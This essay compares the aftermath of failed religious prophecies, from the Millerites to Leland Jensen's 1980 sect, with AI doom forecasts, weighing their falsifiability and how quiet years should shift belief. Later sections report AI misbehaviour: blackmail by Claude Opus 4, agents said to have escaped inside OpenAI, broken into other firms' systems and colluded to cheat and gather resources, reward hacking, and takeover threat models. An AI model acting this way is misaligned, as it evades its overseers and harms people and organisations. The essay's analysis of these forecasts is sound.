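William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. When that prediction failed, the movement twice set a later date, the last being 22 October 1844. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, gives an estimate of 50,000 believers. Adventists still call the aftermath the "Great Disappointment".

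Melton quotes Miller telling his fellow believers, "I confess my error and acknowledge my disappointment." This is a clear case of revision, although Miller still expected Christ to come soon. Most of his followers were less willing to give up the chronology. Some set new dates, including one in 1854, and after each failure fewer people accepted the next. Others decided the calculation was slightly off, and over time this became a general belief that Christ would return at an unknown date.

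The most successful explanation came from Hiram Edson, an Adventist leader in Port Gibson, New York. His group had waited in his barn until midnight on 22 October. At dawn some went home, and Edson prayed with the rest until they had persuaded one another that God would show them their mistake. On the way to comfort other disappointed Adventists, Edson thought about the Millerite image of Christ as a high priest who would step out of the temple in heaven to greet his followers on earth. After rereading the Letter to the Hebrews, he concluded that the Millerites had the right date, but that Christ had entered the innermost room of the heavenly temple that day and had work to do there before coming to earth.

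Edson reinterpreted Miller's prediction so that it did not have to count as wrong. Nobody on earth could check his explanation, which let believers keep Miller's arithmetic and explain why they had seen nothing. The people who accepted it became the Seventh-day Adventists.

Later writers disagree about whether the Millerites survived. *When Prophecy Fails* says that the movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, while Melton counters that there are several million Millerites today. Melton also says that most Millerites gradually accepted Edson's solution, which is hard to believe because the church that came out of it, the Seventh-day Adventists, had only about 3,500 members when it organized as a denomination in 1863. The movement of 1844 did break up, but one small branch of it became a world church through missionary work long after 1863.

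### The Arizona shelters, 1960

On 4 July 1960 the members of a Pentecostal church went underground to wait for a nuclear attack. The psychologists Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied them to test Festinger's theory and published the results in 1962 as *Prophecy Fails Again*. They used the pseudonyms "Church of the True Word" for the group and "Mrs. Shepard" for its prophet, but newspaper reports make it almost certain that the group was the Full Gospel congregation in Benson, Arizona. According to Time, most of its members had moved to the town within the previous six months and had built about thirty houses and a church.

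*Sect Members Hide From 'Prophesied' Nuclear Attack* (1960), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, describes how police with search warrants broke into one of the houses two days later. They found a trap door in a bedroom closet, a second trap door under it, and under that an annoyed Glenn Scott with his family and about fifteen other people. Scott said they were doing what the government had told everyone to do about civil defence, and indicated that they would come out if no attack had happened by Saturday.

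Of about 135 people who entered the shelters, 103 stayed for 42 days, until the prophet told them to leave. *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983), a study of a similar group twenty years later, gives these figures in its summary of the case. According to Melton, the congregation gathered in its church within hours, and Mrs. Shepard asked, "Did you have victory?" They answered together that they did. They then reread the written record of her messages and found that none of the prophecies had said an attack was imminent. They decided that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn a sleeping world.

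The group Hardyck and Braden studied made no effort to win converts, although reporters were following the members and they had plenty of chances. This contradicts Festinger's theory about proselytizing. Later summaries disagree about whether the members kept their belief. Kelly writes that Hardyck and Braden looked for enduring conviction and proselytizing and found neither. This is misleading about conviction, because both Melton and Balch and his colleagues report that the members' faith stayed firm. Balch's team adds that the members still thought war was imminent.

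That finding may be unreliable because, as Balch and colleagues point out, Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews after the event, and members of an unusual religion may tell outsiders what they think they should feel. In their own research, Balch and colleagues often found that members' memories of a failed date differed from what observers had seen at the time.

Hardyck and Braden suggested that Festinger had left out two conditions. Outsiders had mocked the 1954 group mercilessly, while the press treated the shelter group fairly, so the shelter group's members had less need to justify themselves. Members of a close community may also reassure one another enough that they don't need reassurance from converts. Both ideas are plausible, but Hardyck and Braden thought of them after seeing the result.

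### Nuclear war at 5:55 p.m., 29 April 1980

The best-documented case is a small sect in Missoula, Montana, called the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant. The Baha'i Faith disavows any connection with the sect and had expelled its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, in 1960. In 1969 a court convicted Jensen of a sexual offence against a fifteen-year-old patient, and in prison he came to believe he was a figure prophesied in the Bible. He combined biblical prophecy with measurements of the Great Pyramid and announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980.

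Balch and his colleagues joined the group's activities about a month earlier, openly and with Jensen's permission. They argue that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions. Jensen had written that a religion unable to name the day and hour of the holocaust "lacks Divine Guidance", so he had made everything he taught depend on the date. Members had gone into debt to build shelters, and some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him. About 150 people in four states planned to go underground.

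In the shelter that Balch observed, hardly anyone remarked on the appointed minute as it passed. Members went on with small jobs, and some slipped out through the unfinished door. At about half past eight a large group went to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Soon afterwards Jensen moved the date to 7 May, and then to 22 or 23 May. He later admitted to the researchers that by then he was "grasping at straws."

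The sect stopped proselytizing. Recruiting had been central to the group, which had a teaching manual and a public speaking club. On 16 May Jensen brought a box of his books to a meeting and urged everyone to teach as never before, but nobody took a copy. The introductory classes for newcomers ended, and members told the researchers that they spoke about their faith only if somebody asked.

Active membership fell as well. About 80 people had come to the communal meal on the eve of the predicted date, 36 came on 16 May, and 11 came on 27 September. Some of those who stopped coming were friends and relatives who had never known much about Jensen's teaching. Others were exhausted or wanted to escape the quarrels that had broken out.

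Whether people kept believing depended on where they lived. Six months later the researchers could find only four defectors in Missoula, three of whom had been central figures. Everyone else there still said they believed in Jensen, though many admitted to doubts. The group collapsed elsewhere, with all the believers in Arkansas leaving, along with most of those in Colorado and Wyoming. The researchers had only eight interviews from outside Montana, however, and warn that their exact numbers are uncertain.

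Balch and colleagues think this group and the shelter group fared differently because of what happened during the first hours. The Arizona leaders had an intercom between shelters and could deal with doubts as they arose, and they then faced the press together. Jensen had made no plan to stay in touch with his followers, and they did not meet as a group for more than two weeks. By the time he gave them a clear explanation, they had got used to staying away. This hypothesis fits the facts, but with only three groups to compare, many other differences between them would fit too.

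The sect survived, and some teaching had resumed by 1982, mostly by newer members. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) covers twenty dates that Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, set for disasters between 1980 and 1995. In 1994 the sect had 66 members in Montana and fewer than twenty elsewhere.

Jensen and Chase answered each failure with more press releases, some sent as far as the Vatican, and Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record", while ordinary members gradually stopped caring about the dates. When Jensen predicted that Halley's comet would strike in 1986, members were excited but made almost no preparations, and some suggested beforehand that the comet might be another test. By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still put much weight on the dates. The others kept their faith in Jensen's mission and spent their time on committees,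 a choir and a television show.

The 1997 account supports Festinger's theory a little more than the 1983 one does. It says that the leaders stepped up their efforts to spread the message after each failure, but in 1983 Balch and colleagues described even Jensen's efforts after the first date as subdued. He issued one press release, wrote a letter that the local paper never printed, and answered reporters who called him. The 1997 account also says that nobody defected for six months, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of the groups outside Montana that summer. The 1983 article is the better source on 1980 because it was written sooner after the events.

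### Jehovah's Witnesses and 1975

Jehovah's Witnesses have predicted the apocalypse several times. Their founder, Charles Taze Russell, expected God's kingdom to take over the earth in 1914. The Watch Tower Society, which directs the movement, now teaches that Christ began to rule invisibly in heaven that year, an explanation close to Edson's.

The 1975 date came from a book that the Society published in 1966. According to Feuerbacher's critical history, *1975 New Information*, the book contained a chronological table in which 6,000 years of human history ended in 1975. The Society printed warnings against being too definite about the year, but it also printed a good deal of material encouraging people to look forward to it. Feuerbacher complains that Witnesses now play down that encouragement. Festinger's third condition is that events must be able to refute the belief. Because the Society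 printed both warnings and encouragement, its prediction meets this condition much less clearly than Jensen's did.

Singelenberg (1989), in *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that missionary work by Dutch Jehovah's Witnesses rose significantly in expectation of the predicted date. According to Kelly, the same study found that the prophecy's failure harmed recruiting. The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt had found the same pattern in his 1970 review of the movement's earlier dates. Witnesses recruited hardest when they thought the end was near, because the deadline gave them a reason to hurry, and recruited less once it had failed to come. This is the reverse of what *When Prophecy Fails* predicted.

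Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, objects to treating these episodes as failed predictions. The paper argues that neither biblical scholars nor the Watch Tower Society shares Festinger's idea of prophecy as a forecast that can fail, and that the Society has revised its calculations through four distinct periods. That may well describe how the Society understands its own work, but Dutch members who gave up their evenings to knock on more doors before 1975 were still acting on a date.

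| Group and date | Belief afterwards | Membership afterwards | Proselytizing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millerites, 1844 | Most still expected Christ soon | Movement split; one branch later grew very large | Edson's circle turned first to fellow believers |
| Arizona shelter group, 1960 | Firm, according to later interviews | 32 of 135 left the shelters early | None observed |
| Baha'i sect, 1980 | Professed by nearly everyone in Missoula, lost by most elsewhere | Fell sharply; under 90 in 1994 | Stopped, then partly resumed by 1982 |
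| Jehovah's Witnesses, 1975 | The Society kept its central teachings | The organization survived | Fell, after rising before the date |

### Four ways to explain a missed date

Leaders have explained failed predictions in a fairly small number of ways, and four come up repeatedly. Melton and the sociologist Lorne Dawson, who reviewed the literature in 1999, describe most of the explanations, and Balch's team counted seven in the Baha'i sect alone.

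One explanation is that the event took place on a spiritual plane. In 1814 Joanna Southcott, an English prophet with a large following, announced at 64 that she would give birth to a holy child named Shiloh. Several doctors confirmed the pregnancy, but no baby came, and she died soon after the symptoms disappeared. A follower named George Turner then explained that Shiloh had been real and that God had taken him to heaven directly from the womb. Melton calls this "spiritualization" and regards it as the most lasting kind of explanation, because no later event can refute it. Turner gave up that advantage by predicting that Shiloh would return in 1820. When Shiloh didn't, Turner lost credibility to a rival, John Wroe, who said that the child would return after a period of testing but didn't say how long it would last.

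A leader can also say the calculation was wrong. Chase predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York on 29 November 1992. In February 1993, terrorists bombed the World Trade Center with ordinary explosives. Chase then found a verse in Daniel about lives prolonged "for a season and a time", decided that a season meant three months, and announced that he had predicted the attack to the second.

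The third explanation is that the failure was a test. After 1980 Jensen told his followers that Noah had also been wrong about the flood several times, and that these false alarms had separated the faithful from the rest. He later called the 1980 date "God's fire drill".

Finally, believers may say that God called the disaster off, because of their prayers or out of mercy. The best-known example is the 1954 group's message about having spread so much light. After the World Trade Center attack, Chase similarly said that God had spared New York and that the prediction had served as a wake-up call.

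Believers who admit a miscalculation partly revise their claim by accepting that the date was wrong, while those who say it was fulfilled spiritually concede almost nothing. Chase admitted a miscalculation but conceded little else. He distinguished a prophecy, which comes from God, from a prediction, which is a human reading of scripture, and said that he and Jensen couldn't be false prophets because they had never claimed to be prophets.

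Melton thinks explanations alone do not hold a group together. Members also need to meet, pray and encourage one another, as Edson's group did in the barn before he had an explanation. The Baha'i sect's experience gives this some support, because Jensen had several explanations within days but his followers were not meeting to hear them.

### Do groups usually survive?

Melton argues that religious groups tend to survive a failed prediction because it is only one part of the beliefs and friendships that hold them together. Outsiders notice the prediction because it is the only part that interests them. When it fails, members fall back on the rest, and Melton writes that such times of testing "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups." Dawson was more cautious and warned against relying on the 1954 study, but he concluded that the record, on the whole, supported Festinger's expectation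 that many groups would survive.

Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group. Part of the argument concerns survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted long enough to be observed. Seventh-day Adventists have archives, historians and millions of members, so any survey of failed prophecies will include them. A group of thirty people that falls apart within a month may leave only a line in a local newspaper. Scholars who draw their cases from groups that still exist will therefore overestimate how often groups survive.

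Kelly also rechecked the cases in the two reviews. Melton's essay uses four groups as illustrations: the Millerites, Southcott's followers, the Arizona shelter group and the Universal Link, a network of spirit mediums who expected a revelation "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Kelly adds the 1954 group, which Melton discusses at length, and recounts the five as follows:

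- two disintegrated immediately, one of them the 1954 group
- one suffered severe losses
- the fate of one cannot be verified

That leaves one clear survivor out of five. According to Kelly, Dawson's review has similar problems. It lists the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, as a survivor, although Dawson's source says it was already defunct.

The recount badly weakens Melton's claim, but it is less one-sided than it looks. Melton's essay is mainly a critique of the 1954 study, and it presents the leader of the group in that study as still active in 1985, which was true of her but not of her group. Without that group, one of four disintegrated. A group can also survive severe losses, as the Baha'i sect did. And Dawson claimed only that many groups survive, which could be true even if most do not.

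Researchers can avoid survivorship bias by choosing a group before its predicted date arrives and then following it. They did this with the 1954 group and the Baha'i sect. The 1954 group scattered within weeks. The Baha'i sect lost most of its branches and much of its enthusiasm but was still holding meetings sixteen years later. Two cases are too few to show what usually happens, but neither fits the idea that a failed prophecy makes a group stronger.

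Kelly also argues that groups that take their dates from a widely accepted authority, usually the Bible, do better than groups whose dates come from a leader's own revelations, and the cases seem to support this. A Millerite could decide that Miller had misread the Book of Daniel and still trust the book, while Dorothy Martin's followers had no outside authority to fall back on. In 1983, Balch and colleagues similarly suggested that members in Missoula coped because they could turn from Jensen's date to Baha'i teachings more than a century old. Survivorship bias could also explain part of the pattern, since Bible-based movements tend to be larger and leave better records.

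### How often do believers explain a missed date away?

In every case described here, someone explained the failure away, usually a leader and usually within days or weeks. The pattern is real, but nobody can calculate how often it happens, because a group that admits its mistake and disbands gives scholars little to write about. The published cases therefore probably include too few admissions. Miller admitted his error, but his movement is now remembered mainly for the branch that did not admit it.

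Followers' responses vary much more than leaders' do. Some accept the leader's explanation, some leave, and some stay for the company and stop paying attention to dates. All three happened in the Baha'i sect, and the last was the most common after several more failed predictions. Critics who assume the leader's press release describes the whole group will overestimate how many members still believe it.

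The best-known claim about failed prophecies, that groups recruit more after the date passes, has the least support in the record. Melton proposed discarding it in 1985 because no later study had reproduced the finding, and studies of Jehovah's Witnesses suggest the opposite. The closest thing to supporting evidence is that Jensen and Chase kept writing to newspapers, even though their own members wished they would stop.

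## What do warnings of AI doom predict, and can they be shown wrong?

Leland Jensen named the minute at which nuclear war would begin, so by that evening anyone in his shelters could see that it had not come. Warnings about AI are harder to check because they include different kinds of claims. Some people give no date, some predict when a kind of AI will be built but not when a disaster will happen, and others give the odds of a disaster within a stated period. Evidence against one kind of claim may not count against the others, so a critic who says that AI doom claims have failed needs to specify which ones.

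### Conditional claims

A conditional claim has the form "if anyone builds X in this way, Y will follow", with no date for when X will be built. The best-known example is the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying they mean the title literally: "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

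Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In August 2025, they and several others posted a more careful version of their warning on LessWrong. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction."

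This version applies only if someone builds superintelligence with roughly the knowledge and techniques of 2025. If a laboratory used a much better understood method and everyone survived, the claim would not be wrong. "Expected outcome" also leaves some room for luck, unlike the book's title.

Bensinger and colleagues also gave a loose timeline. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. If no such AI exists by 2045, their timeline will look poor, but their conditional claim about what happens if it is built will remain untested.

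### Timelines

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published one of the most closely watched timelines on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

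A forecast like this can be shown wrong. If no company is anywhere near that point by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed down, Lifland and colleagues will have misjudged the pace of progress. The predictions in *AI 2027* itself can also be checked, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have begun to score them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But a failed timeline is not evidence that a superhuman AI researcher would be harmless once built.

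People who discuss AI timelines often have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes between when an AI gains a particular ability, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead. A forecaster could be right about the first and wrong about the last. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far under 50 percent, but thinks humanity losing control of its future that year is a realistic but unlikely possibility.

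### Dated probabilities of catastrophe

By November 2026, several AI safety researchers had publicly given odds of catastrophe within ten years, three years or one. Defenders of AI doom claims often answer the comparison with failed prophecies by saying that the prophesied flood had a date and their claims do not. That is still true of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but no longer of much of what AI safety researchers say in public.

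Yudkowsky accepted a date long before that. In 2017 he made a bet with Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds the fear of AI fanciful. Caplan set out the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, since nobody could collect winnings after the end of the world. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking around on the Earth's surface on that date.

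Yudkowsky could have accepted the bet even if he thought the end less than 50 percent likely. He gets $100 and owes $200 if the end does not come, but he had the use of the money for 13 years. Caplan points out that anyone earning 5.5 percent a year above inflation could double their money over that period without betting. Someone who expected such returns could take Yudkowsky's side while giving doom no chance. At a return of 3 percent above inflation, the bet breaks even at a probability of about 27 percent.

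Yudkowsky's motives make the bet even harder to interpret. He asked Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning bets. Critics can fairly hold Yudkowsky to the date when it comes, but they cannot infer a 50 percent forecast from the bet.

Later bets are more informative because they have less time to run. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, describes a bet with Greg Colburn on the same terms, at $250 against $500. If the world survives, Colburn would need to earn about 19 percent a year above inflation to break even. He appears to be the same person as the Greg Colbourn who has a larger bet that ends sooner. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, an opponent who puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI.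 Colbourn must pay the opponent €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are still alive at the end of 2027.

Caplan adds that he has never met an "AI doomer" who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they would if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is certain of the end, but a person who puts the risk at 20 percent still sees an 80 percent chance of having to repay the loan.

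Statements from late 2026 are more explicit than a bet. Jacob Coxon's resignation warning in September included the words "It could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the headline of Kanchwala (2026). "Could" does not give a probability, so humanity surviving the decade would not contradict Coxon. He was also reporting his colleagues' beliefs, and anyone can check his report by asking them.

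Evan Hubinger answered the next day. He called Coxon correct and wrote of AI killing all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). But his timeframe was longer than Coxon's, since a decade from September 2026 runs to 2036, well past the end of the decade Coxon meant.

In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a higher figure for a much shorter period, a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI misalignment will stop people from living normally (quoted in Wennerberg 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Shlegeris's figure covered death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as major wars or the release of bioweapons. Wennerberg then wonders how anyone could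 stay calm while believing in a 10 to 50 percent chance of human extinction next year, but Shlegeris's estimate was not for extinction alone.

Paul Christiano gave the most detailed forecasts. He once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He put that risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that any one person would be as ineffective against them as against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

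A week later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Paul Christiano about the coming year. In the transcript, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says the risk of takeover is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. On timelines, he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year without a slowdown. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

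| Who and when | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 (bet) | AI ends the world, with no biological humans left on Earth | 1 January 2030 | None stated |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None stated ("could") |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | September 2036 | More than 10% |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Death, enslavement or severe disruption through misaligned AI | November 2027 | About 20% |
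| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | November 2027 | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | November 2029 | About 50% if development continues at full speed |

These dates are specific, and two are less than a year away. But none of these five people said, as Jensen did, that the catastrophe was certain to come by the date.

### What a quiet year shows

Suppose that someone gives even odds to two views. On one view the risk of catastrophe this year is 20 percent, and on the other there is no risk. Then the year passes quietly. The first view gave that outcome an 80 percent chance and the second gave it 100 percent. To update, multiply the starting weight of each view by the chance it gave to what happened, and divide by the total:

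(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 0.44

The quiet year lowers the probability of the first view from 50 percent to about 44 percent. That is some evidence against a forecaster who said 20 percent, but one miss hardly refutes the forecast. If the forecaster had claimed to be certain, the probability would drop to zero, because a quiet year would be impossible if the forecast were right.

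If the forecaster gives the same 20 percent every year and nothing happens, however, confidence in the first view falls to about 34 percent after three years, 25 percent after five and 10 percent after ten. A quiet period is also stronger evidence against a single forecast if that forecast gave a higher probability. Three quiet years at full speed would lower confidence in Christiano's coin-flip forecast from 50 percent to 33 percent, while ten quiet years would lower confidence in a forecast of 10 percent per decade, the bottom of Hubinger's range, only from 50 percent to 47 percent.

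All of this assumes that the danger is already present. In a second pair of views, one puts the risk at 10 percent a year and the other at zero. On the first view, the chance of five quiet years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. If the two views start out equally likely, five quiet years lower the probability of the first to 0.59 / 1.59, or about 37 percent. But if the danger begins only once superhuman AI exists, as Yudkowsky and Soares's claim implies, quiet years before then are equally likely on both views, so the probability stays at 50 percent however many of them pass.

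Critics who count each safe year since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 as a failed prediction assume that the risk had already begun. People who warn of AI doom can deny this without contradicting themselves, but then they can't count those years as support for their claim, because the years didn't test it.

Many people are unsure when the danger begins, and correct reasoning can make them look as if they are retreating to a claim that events cannot disprove. For example, someone might give 50 percent to no danger, 25 percent to a 10 percent yearly risk of catastrophe that has already begun, and 25 percent to a danger that will begin only with superhuman AI. After five years without a catastrophe, their total belief in danger falls from 50 percent to about 44 percent. The superhuman AI version, which those years did not test, grows from half of that belief to 63 percent of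 it. A critic can tell this apart from a real retreat by checking whether the person's total confidence fell.

Shlegeris and Christiano have both said that the risk is present now, so what happens in the coming year is evidence about their predictions. A year without a takeover would count mostly against Christiano's timeline, because the takeover he describes depends largely on superintelligence, and he gives that only a one in three chance of arriving by November 2027. If nobody builds it by then, his view of what would happen afterwards will remain untested.

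### The charge of irrefutability

Marc Andreessen asked in 2023 what would falsify the fear of AI. The most developed version of the charge that this fear is unfalsifiable came in November 2025 from Mechanize, an AI company that works on automating jobs and whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the company's essay, treats Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom.

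In their summary, the book argues that training methods like today's will give AI preferences very different from human ones, and that a sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The book supports this mainly with an analogy to evolution. Just as nobody could easily have predicted that natural selection would produce humans who enjoy ice cream, nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it has more power.

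Barnett and colleagues ask for testable predictions about today's weaker AI, because companies train it with the methods that the book condemns. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof, but they call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable".

Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares handle the existing evidence. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that weren't in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting mass murder. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies have repeatedly trained their models to sound friendly, so friendliness reveals little about what is underneath. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker's homemade cookies might likewise be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

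The book's online appendix does list bad behavior by AIs, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues argue that these are recognizably human vices, so they fit the theory that AIs have human-like drives better than the theory that they have alien ones. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about AI for years without foreseeing today's language models or how easily they could be made to behave well, then said their theory had been compatible with both all along.

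If blackmail by an AI makes the theory more likely, then the absence of blackmail must make it at least slightly less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by calling friendliness "just not very much evidence" rather than none. The two effects can also differ in size. If a dangerous AI and a safe one would both be polite nearly all the time, politeness is weak evidence of safety, while one clear betrayal might be strong evidence of danger. Even so, people who treat a year of bad AI behavior as confirmation should be able to describe a year that would have reassured them.

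Another disagreement explains why tests on current AI persuade only one side. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers can test their ideas only on AI too weak to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do it. Barnett and colleagues see no such sharp line. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and say AI will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice and correct problems. They say this is how OpenAI made its models more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5. If the middle stage is long, Barnett and colleagues are right that the theory should face tests along the way. But there may be little time to learn from that stage if AI researchers soon start improving AI very quickly, as Lifland and colleagues expect.

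### Replies to the charge

The most direct reply is that AI has started to behave as the theory would lead one to expect. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) reviewed events since the book's publication in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary (So8res is Soares's user name). According to the post, AI agents at OpenAI got loose inside the company in May 2026 and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. Groups of agents had also worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

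Ten months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had written that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing AI, and gave flattery and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) as examples. Agents that break into other companies are a much closer precedent for what the book describes, so the complaint that nothing in current AI supports the theory is now somewhat weaker. It is less clear that the theory predicted these events better than its rivals did, because an AI that merely pursues its task too aggressively might also cheat and seek more resources. The incidents are good evidence that AI can become hard to control, but weaker evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone.

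Some people who fear AI accept the good behavior at face value. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), judged most current models "pretty well aligned" and said he would probably trust one Claude model's considered values over an average human's. He was still very worried about later models. Since he and Barnett's team largely agree about the record so far, his position shows how little a good record can settle.

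Another reply is that engineers routinely make conditional claims. An engineer can warn that a bridge will collapse if it is built with a certain steel without saying when anyone will build it, and nobody calls this prophecy. Other engineers can test the claim by looking up the steel's strength in published tables or loading a small sample until it breaks. AI has no agreed equivalent of those tables. Cegłowski made a similar point when he compared AI risk with the danger from the first atomic bomb, which physicists could calculate in advance.

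Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is therefore hard to refute for reasons other than its conditional form. One possible test comes from a prediction market question, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*. Forecasters predict whether Yudkowsky will publicly admit he was wrong if advanced AI comes to earn a larger share of world output than human labor and people are still alive. He could answer that the AI doing the work was not yet superintelligent, so the test would be fairer if he agreed to it beforehand. It would also come so late that it would be of little use to anyone.

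One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that they refused to count anything except empirical evidence. The reader has a point, in that an argument with true premises and valid steps does not need an experiment. But the premises here are about what training does to an AI, and experiments are the obvious way to test them. Kraus (2025) probably makes a better criticism of the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, as the title suggests. Researchers may still settle those questions, which they could never do with an irrefutable claim.

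The objection that doom warnings cannot be refuted also applies to predictions that superintelligence would be safe. If tests on today's AI cannot show that superintelligence would be deadly, they cannot show that it would be safe either. A claim that is hard to test may well be true, but the difficulty is a reason to avoid great confidence, such as that expressed in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

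### When people heed a warning

If governments and companies take Christiano's advice and slow down, and November 2029 arrives without a takeover, critics will say the warning was a false alarm, and the people who gave it will say that heeding it prevented a takeover. Humanity survives under both explanations, so its survival gives no reason to prefer either.

Forecasters deal with this partly by attaching conditions. Christiano's even odds apply if development continues as fast as possible, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. These conditions are sensible, but they become an excuse if nobody says in advance how much slowing would void the forecast. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he told Patel could take six to twelve months. If they did, his forecast might no longer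 apply, or its date might just move a year later, and it would help to know which before the original date arrives.

The claim that a warning averted the disaster resembles the explanation Dorothy Martin's group gave, that God had called off the flood. In the AI case, outsiders can check whether governments passed laws and companies delayed their models, but they can't observe what would have happened otherwise. If a city closes a bridge because of an engineer's warning, inspectors can still test the steel and find out whether the engineer was right. Researchers could similarly use a slowdown in AI development to study how dangerous the most advanced models are, and so check a warning even after people have heeded it.

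Humanity's survival might not settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right. In a small play-money market, *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?*, traders gave a 33 percent chance to an "AI winter" (a long stall in progress), 27 percent to a benign superintelligence, 17 percent to an effective international moratorium and 23 percent to something else. Only the benign superintelligence would clearly count against Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. A stall or a moratorium, which together make up half of the total, would leave it untested. The market's question is based on the assumption that continued development leads to catastrophe, so its prices are not evidence about the danger itself.

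### "Consider chilling out in 2028"

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025 by a longtime member of the community around LessWrong, proposed that members pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 came and the situation still felt "basically like it does today." The author compared this to a stop loss order, an instruction to a broker to sell a share if it falls below a set price. Investors give such orders in advance because they know they may later find reasons to hold on.

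The author suspected that talk of AI danger was like a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise endlessly but is really repeating, and that by 2028 people would be saying their timelines had been a little short but human-level AI was very near. To explain this, the author suggested that some people might carry distress from early childhood and express it through talk of doom, which would make every real problem seem more dire than it was. The author admitted that this would be hard to disprove, and asked readers what they could observe by 2028 that would distinguish such a distortion from a real danger.

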